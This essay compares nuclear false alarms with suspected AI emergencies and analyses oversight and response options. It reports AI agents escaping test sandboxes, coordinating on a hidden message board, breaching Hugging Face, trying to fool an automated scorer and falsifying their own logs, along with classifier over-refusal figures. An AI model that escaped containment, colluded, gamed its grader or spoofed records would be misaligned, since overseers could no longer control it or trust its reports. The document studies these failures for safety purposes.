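Automated advice can push people the other way, through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls this bias the chief danger in teams of people and machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations,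 contrast it with the opposite finding, algorithm aversion, in which people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. They thought a person's knowledge of AI might determine which tendency is stronger.

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a security setting. They varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI, and whether the adviser was described as highly or less competent. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

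The middle group is a concern for the military because a short course on a new system could leave people with that level of knowledge. This is a guess, since Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not train anyone. No lives depended on the answers either, and if algorithm aversion grows with the stakes, officers facing a nuclear alarm might rely on a machine less than the survey suggests. But they might rely on it anyway if a deadline left them no time to consult anything else.

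Air defence provides rare real-world cases of people using automated systems to decide against a deadline. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air-defence incidents, alongside cases involving Tesla's Autopilot and airliners, and concludes that automation bias can make otherwise knowledgeable users commit obvious errors. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

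A person made the final decision, and waiting a little longer would probably have corrected the machine's error. The crew believed they were the missile's target, so waiting looked dangerous.

### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

On 13 January 2018, a drill led to a false alert on phones across Hawaii, which warned of an incoming ballistic missile and said "this is not a drill". Seventeen days later, *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert system.

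The state's emergency management agency had been running unannounced missile drills. That morning the night supervisor held one at the change of shift, because responding well would be harder then. The incoming day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the night staff, so he was not in position to oversee his own. At 8.05 the night supervisor telephoned the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill", contrary to the agency's script.

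Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later said he heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". Other officers in the room understood that it was a drill. Within two minutes he had chosen the live alert from a drop-down menu that also contained the test messages. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests, and he clicked yes.

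In January, Wiley could not tell whether the officer had believed in the missile or had picked the wrong menu item, because the officer refused to speak to the FCC. By April, the FCC had concluded in its final report that he "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. This affects the choice of remedy, because a confirmation box can catch a slip of the mouse, but an officer who believes that missiles are coming will click yes however the box is worded.

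The officer's colleagues had the information he lacked and would have caught the mistake, but the agency had no rule requiring a second officer or a supervisor to approve a missile alert. A return call to Pacific Command would also have settled the matter, because it knew that nobody had launched anything. The FCC blamed human error and inadequate safeguards, and considered a second person's approval the most important missing safeguard. It also criticised the software for running tests and live alerts through the same interface. NORAD had made a similar mistake in 1979 by testing software on its live warning computer.

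The agency learned of the error almost at once, when the officer's phone received the alert at 8.08. A minute later, the agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. The public correction went out over the same channels as the alert at 8.45. Wiley's timeline breaks down the 38 minutes between the alert and the correction.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.07 to 8.12 | 5 | Discovered the error, told the governor, Pacific Command and the police, and cancelled further transmission |
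| 8.12 to 8.27 | 15 | Called county agencies and broadcasters, dealt with jammed phone lines, posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8.20 |
| 8.27 to 8.31 | 4 | Discussed what kind of correction to send and consulted FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
| 8.31 to 8.45 | 14 | Wrote the correction in the alert software and sent it |

The cancellation at 8.12 stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but it did not tell people who had already received the alert that it was wrong. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready and no procedure for sending one. The governor did not pass on the denial until 8.24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

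*FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that Hawaii needed no one's approval to correct the alert. State officials told the inspectors that they knew this but thought it prudent to call FEMA for advice because the alert had been so serious. Several officials who knew the alert was false hesitated to correct it, although a single officer had sent it in two minutes.

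Hawaii's public warning was reversible in principle, but nobody had prepared a way to reverse it. DHS OIG found that FEMA did not require alert software to let users preview or cancel a message. Officials in Monterey Park, California, had the same problem when they accidentally sent a live message instead of a test and their software could not cancel it.

After the false missile alert, Hawaii's emergency management agency made simple changes. It required two qualified officers to approve every alert and test, required that supervisors hear about drills in advance, and wrote a correction template. The FCC also advised warning staff to stop saying "this is not a drill" in drills, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). On the day of the false alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged that false alarms can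 erode public confidence in warnings, the effect Simmons and Sutter found with tornadoes.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are so old.

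Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see. Tactical nuclear use scored 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850 and all-out war scored 1,000.

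At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and strategic threats appeared in 76 percent. Nuclear threats made opponents back down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reported the 95 percent figure for threats, but the paper gives the same figure for actual use.

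In nine games the players knew of no deadline. In the other twelve, the scenario set a turn by which the crisis would end.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in turns | 21.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median highest action | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (above a strategic threat) |
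| Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the change. It held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. In games with a deadline, it sometimes held back until the last turns and then attacked opponents who had learned to expect restraint. In one such game it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure" risked pushing its assessments towards the worst case. Claude's median highest action was about 850 with or without a deadline, so its results got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 behaved differently.

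If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have come in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but the sample is small and the two sets of games also differed in other ways. GPT-5.2 played Claude in three of its four open-ended games but in three of its eight deadline games. A more serious problem is that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, including one about fear of a first strike and another about the survival of the regime, and the open-ended games had neither. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the story around it, though he thinks the models' consistent behaviour points to the deadline. A better test would run each scenario twice, once with the turn limit and once without.

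A deadline also means something different in these games. GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to think on the last turn as on the first, but it had no later turn in which to recover. The games therefore show what a model does when it believes it is about to lose permanently. A president with a missile warning faces that problem too, but he may also lack the time to check the warning. Payne's models had no warning to check, because their opponents' attacks were real moves in the game.

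Payne's scoring rules may also explain some of the aggression. After each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, with some restrictions on strategic threats, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces, but players won by gaining territory. Payne finds it "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" that no model made a concession, but this seems less puzzling in a game where the less aggressive side loses territory every turn.

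Payne built accidents into the games. They struck nuclear-level actions 5 to 15 percent of the time and pushed them one to three steps further up the list. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. In two of those games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some of the paper's footnotes incorrectly describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen it. An online commentary, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this two-to-one split and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. The split depends on a setting Payne picked, so it can't be used to estimate how often real accidents happen. But only the player whose move went wrong knew it was an accident, which is realistic for a crisis.

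In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley argue that games between models should not be treated as wargames, because they produce data about models rather than about human judgement, which wargames exist to study. They are not surprised that models escalate. Published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and the franker private discussions rarely reach the training data.

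This is plausible, and Payne largely agrees that his subject is "machine psychology". But it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline, since the model was presumably trained on the same strategists' writing. Payne suggests that training on human ratings taught the model restraint, but only up to a point, and that the deadline pushed it past that point. Panda and Reddie reverse this idea, reporting it as an explanation of how such training makes models escalate.

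Other researchers have since widened the tests. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and examines whether prompting in another language, such as Japanese, can strengthen restraint through the culture associated with that language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and proliferation as well as escalation. Newer versions have replaced Payne's three models, as he expected they soon would, so his percentages describe systems that fewer and fewer people use. His more durable finding is that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another, so anyone testing a model for use in a crisis should vary the time frame.

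### Promises to keep a human in control

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He was more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

Governments' promises have mostly concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement did not define control or provide a means of verification. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive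 human action to execute a president's nuclear orders. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but it does not bind the nuclear powers.

"Informing" is the important word in the American promise, because a government could honour the Lima statement in full while showing its leader only a single AI-written assessment, with eight minutes left to act on it.

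Some incentives work against even the narrower promise. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz in which automating nuclear threats could make them more credible because it reduces human control. Their article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The temptation to automate should be greatest for a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. A government confident that it could still retaliate doesn't need to launch on warning, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz expects such governments to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

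Evidence suggests that a human check is not enough when time is short, though Harold Brown had told President Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable mistake. People approved the Hawaii alert and fired the Patriot before anyone had consulted the evidence that would have corrected them. Most of Weiner and Kütt's volunteers chose to escalate on a warning they could not verify. The human check worked in 1979 and 1980 because officers had independent sensor data and time to look at it.

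None of these cases combines a nuclear decision, an AI adviser and a real shortage of time. An experiment could come close by giving trained officers the same false alarm and the same AI assessment of it. Some officers would have five minutes to decide and others thirty, and half of each group would also see the raw sensor data.

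## AI alarms so far and the fast responses proposed

In July 2026 people had to respond to a suspected AI emergency outside any experiment. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an AI agent system, software in which a language model plans and takes many steps on its own. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, which had escaped from a test.

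### An attacker nobody could name

By the time of its announcement, Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, closed the security holes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing access keys and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know that an unreleased OpenAI research model had carried out most of the attack, joined by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. It wrongly suspected that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked out of its safeguards or a freely downloadable model with none. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report only that an autonomous agent was responsible.

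The attack appeared to come from an innocent party. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints part of Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes how the agents took over a code-testing sandbox belonging to another company's customer and used it as their base. They also used access keys that users had accidentally exposed online. A counterattack on the apparent source on 16 July would have hit that customer. It might also have destroyed some of the best evidence, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs retrieved from the sandbox.

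Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who runs the site, asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. Nothing Hugging Face had published by 16 July ruled out a Chinese model. The only Chinese model known to be involved was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, warns policymakers against sorting models into safe and dangerous by country of origin.

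Hugging Face did not need to know who was responsible before making its repairs, because they would have worked against any attacker. Of its responses, the report to law enforcement came closest to an accusation, and a company can withdraw a complaint. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether Hugging Face would do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

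### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had better evidence than Hugging Face and had it earlier. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test in isolated sandboxes with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal server, and they used this server to get out of the sandboxes.

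Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and began leaving each other notes on the server. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

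OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were probing the network and using the package server as a message board | Advised that the run need not stop | Ran their own commands on the server, which crashed on 4 July |
| 5 July | Someone had created an administrator account on the server and installed plugins that could run commands | Took the server offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July |
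| 17 July | Unidentified agents had attacked Hugging Face | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| 19 July, 12.03 | Accounts linked to the server were behaving oddly | Investigated, and began stopping the runs at 17.37 | Read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine before 17.37 |

The alarm on 27 June was real, and the staff had the facts right but misjudged how much it mattered, probably because hacking is expected in a hacking test. On 5 July they did stop the tests, but a pause that is easy to reverse is also easy to end too early. They restarted after two days, once they had fixed the weaknesses they had found, while the people in charge of incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

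On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. Nobody yet had any reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have stopped the test without knowing about its victims, and an immediate halt would have lost it some computing time. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

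Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That is a fair criticism of the decision on 27 June, but the alerts that mattered are also easier to identify in hindsight. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts in those months came to nothing.

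The agents' motive took longer to establish than their identity. Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the test answers. METR concluded in late August that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

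METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also worked on falsifying their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some spoofing, all of it on a small scale. In a future emergency, an AI may have altered the log of its own actions, so investigators will want a second record that the AI could not access.

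### Anthropic's tests and the training pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some of the break-ins as early as April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had let live targets into a simulated attack, the reverse of NORAD's error in 1979, when a simulated attack entered its live display. Halting the evaluation would not have removed the package from those 15 systems, so a fast halt matters most before anything gets out. Until the July disclosure, a defender at one of the three organisations would have had an intrusion to explain without any public explanation from Anthropic.

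METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are all confirmed, so they are of little help in estimating how often a suspected incident turns out to be false. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

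OpenAI's broader pauses came later. On 18 August, four weeks after tracing the attack to its own agents, it said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed the start of its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI lifted both pauses, and their direct effect was a few weeks' delay. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

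The September pause had a smaller trigger and came much faster. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

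In June OpenAI let a run continue after agents broke its rules, but in September it stopped nearly everything over a prohibited chatbot query. Although the query seems to have harmed nobody, it was the same kind of failure that had led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### What people propose to do on suspicion

Proposals for fast action range from ending a test to bombing a data centre. The table sets out what each would require.

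| Action | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | A severe alert from an automated monitor | Only the alert, unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Safety, security and research staff on call | Yes, from the last saved copy of the model |
| Cutting off a user or network | A suspicious request, or signs of an intrusion | A classifier score above a set limit, or a security team's judgement | Software or security staff | Yes, though urgent work may stop |
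| Shutting down a model or data centre | Signs that an AI system is beyond its operators' control | No agreed standard | The developer or a government | Usually, but users lose the service meanwhile |
| Sabotaging a rival's project | A rival seems close to a decisive lead, or to losing control of its AI | Secret intelligence, with no agreed standard | National leaders | Cyber damage sometimes, a missile strike never |
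| Shutting down the internet, or disabling electronics with nuclear explosions at high altitude | An uncontrolled AI has spread around the world | No agreed standard | Several governments together | The internet perhaps, the explosions never |

OpenAI now has monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

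This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, and the action threshold supports the change. If a needless pause does a hundredth as much harm as a missed breach, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alarm is more than about 1 percent likely to be true. OpenAI says the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but that claim concerns one past attack, and the rule's success will also depend on how often the monitor pages people needlessly. Staff who get too many needless pages may start calling an alert false when they mean it is unimportant.

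OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. The software would act on the alarm without a human check, but a false alarm would at worst interrupt a test.

### Cutting off access

AI companies already routinely cut off access on suspicion, using classifiers to block requests that appear dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that one Anthropic system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. A successor described in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Nearly all such traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false-positive rates.

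Even the lower figure means 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, ten of the 500 refused requests would be dangerous, or one in fifty. That rate is tolerable when a false alarm leaves a user with one unanswered question.

False alarms did more harm at Hugging Face. To work out what the agents had done, its staff submitted real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. A false-alarm rate averaged over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often this will happen, since an investigator handling malicious code during an attack is a very unusual user and closely resembles the people the classifier is meant to stop. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers,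 and advises other defenders to have a self-hosted model ready before an incident.

### Shutting down a model

A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Shutting down a model that people already use is harder to do safely. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and calls on governments to create an international "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere.

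OpenAI's experience in July suggests that the first difficulty is stopping the models at all. The company did not shut down the known workloads of the model family involved until 23 July, three days after the link to Hugging Face emerged. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still running. It is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company.

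*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues, examines how governments might prepare to detect a loss of control, escalate the report to the right people, and contain the damage. It found that governments and companies lack even a shared definition of the emergency, so a company and a ministry could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to invoke the plan. Exercises and agreed escalation procedures would help settle this before an emergency, when there is more time.

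Another RAND paper, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines last resorts such as shutting down the global internet, detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. He doubts that they would work reliably, and the nuclear explosions would do enormous damage even if the alarm was false.

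### Sabotage as deterrence

The most developed case for acting against another country is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would do nothing while a rival built an AI that gave it lasting dominance, and that the rival might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten everyone. Each state therefore has reason to sabotage a project that seems close to building such an AI, and the expectation of sabotage should deter rivals from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

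The sabotage would increase in steps, beginning with spying and covert interference in training runs. A state could then launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, if all else failed, bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang know that mistakes could start a war. They want governments to explain the steps to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and make projects transparent enough for rivals to see that they are harmless.

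In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold disputes the assumption that states can see one another's AI progress. He argues that chips, electricity use and staffing are poor indicators of what a model can do, so a state that relied on them could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI progress is gradual, with no obvious moment to strike. A missile launch, by contrast, is a definite event, though the sensors that report it can be wrong.

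RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr focus on escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under MAIM, states threaten to strike first at something a rival may be building, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power whose data centres were attacked might well retaliate, and its leaders could not be sure that the strikes would stop at the data centres.

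Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue largely by comparing alternatives, saying that a state that renounces sabotage must either trust its rivals or accept whatever they build. This is a serious point if a rival really is weeks from an uncontrollable AI. But it does not improve the evidence a state would act on, and covert sabotage depends on identifying the right project and judging correctly how close it is to such an AI.

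Events at OpenAI suggest how both an AI developer and an outside government could mistake an accident for a state's attack. In early July, OpenAI staff found an unauthorised administrator account and hostile plugins on a server that had just crashed. Agents in OpenAI's own tests were responsible, but if governments routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, the staff could easily have taken this for a foreign attack. An outside government investigating the Hugging Face break-in, which was also an accident, could have blamed a state for it.

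In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025), participants played senior US security officials facing cyberattacks of unclear origin. Their choice of response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

### The US-China incident channel

A direct line between governments is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. China and the United States tried to start one in 2024, at a meeting of officials in Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four attendees, that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The idea returned in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

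The two countries held their first AI dialogue that September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Afterwards, both governments issued statements promising a bilateral communication channel for incidents and another exchange by November, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House statement used "SI", short for super intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing's used "AI". InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, pointed out that the two sides had not settled which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would share.

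On 11 November the US and China were still establishing the direct line, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the dialogue had begun. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to continue the work in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi again.

Specialists disagree about what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests sending one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July attack would have met Triolo's test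 but probably not Chan's. Chan's version would produce fewer false alarms, but the first message might arrive only after people had been hurt.

Triolo also says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The July dates support this. Suppose Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether an American model was attacking a Chinese company. Washington would have asked OpenAI, which was then asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. Washington could honestly have replied that no American company knew anything about it, but three days later that reply would have looked like a lie.

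## Whether the nuclear lesson applies to AI emergencies

The argument against hair-trigger responses to suspected AI emergencies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Detectors of rare emergencies give mostly false alarms.
2. A short deadline forces people to act before independent checks arrive.
3. The response is hard to undo, or it provokes retaliation.
4. Therefore nobody should tie such a response automatically to an alarm.

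All three premises hold for launch on warning in peacetime. They hold for only some AI emergencies and only some responses to them. A company can restart a training run it has halted, but a government cannot undo the bombing of a foreign data centre.

A short deadline for responding makes a hair trigger dangerous because it leaves no time for checks, but it is also the main reason anyone would want one. A government that has weeks to check an alarm gains little by acting on it automatically.

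### How other writers use the comparison

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the most detailed plan for AI emergencies, takes the idea of an escalation ladder from Cold War strategy. It takes the idea of an automatic circuit-breaker partly from nuclear reactors, which shut themselves down when a reading goes outside safe limits. Reactors are a counterexample to any general rule against automatic responses. Engineers accept automatic shutdown because losing some electricity to a false alarm is better than risking a meltdown by missing a real one.

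Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about AI's risks. Hatz replies that these differences matter most for copying nuclear institutions. Drawing a cautionary lesson requires much less similarity between the two technologies.

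That reply is sound but incomplete. Even a cautionary lesson applies only if the cause of failure is the same in both fields, so the premises need testing one at a time. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups: the early control of new technologies, strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None covers warning systems, so false alarms have probably had less attention than treaties and inspections.

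*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, since both carry irreversible risks. It identifies the speed at which AI spreads as the main difference and calls for governance at "software speed". A reader who accepts this could conclude that responses to AI alarms should be faster than responses to nuclear alarms.

Wildeford and Delaney reject the nuclear analogy for deterrence. They think a race for superintelligent AI could cause confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear. If they are right, a hasty response would be more dangerous in an AI emergency than in a nuclear one.

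### Whether most AI alarms are false

Whether the nuclear lesson applies depends on what the alarm indicates. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents breaking out of tests or ignoring their instructions are no longer rare, so alarms about such behavior may often be correct. Nobody has published the figures needed to determine how often.

The arithmetic for missile attacks does apply to alarms that an AI has escaped everyone's control. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. Nobody has confirmed a case, so early alarms of this kind will almost all be false unless the detectors are extraordinarily good.

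People who correctly detect an AI agent outside its sandbox could easily conclude that there is a global emergency, but the detection is weak evidence of one. The radar crew of October 1979 made a similar mistake when they accurately tracked a falling rocket body and reported it as a missile.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) raises the opposite concern. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs a higher-level response and applies them to ten incidents, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm. It concludes that current frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, systematically miss some kinds of harm. A framework that assesses each incident separately cannot detect harm that builds up across many small ones. One that covers only distinct events will miss continuous harm, such as the effect of chatbots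 on their users' mental health.

This is good evidence of missed emergencies, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because all ten test cases were incidents. A warning system can easily miss too many emergencies and also raise too many false alarms. The harms that Gomez and colleagues describe also build up slowly, so a sudden drastic response would do little to reduce them. The researchers propose setting a tolerable level of harm in advance and monitoring against it, as financial regulators do.

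### Who sets the deadline

An ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive, which limits how long a president has to decide. No such figure exists for AI. Gruetzemacher thinks some emergencies could move faster than people can decide, for instance if many AI agents began competing for electricity or money in a spiral like a stock-market flash crash. He also describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system escapes but before it has copied itself to enough computers to be hard to stop. Responders in that window would feel the same pressure as a president with vulnerable missile silos, because their best option would soon be gone.

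The July attack was slower. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs more than three weeks before they began stopping the runs. Sabotage of a foreign project has no natural deadline, because building and training a large model takes months.

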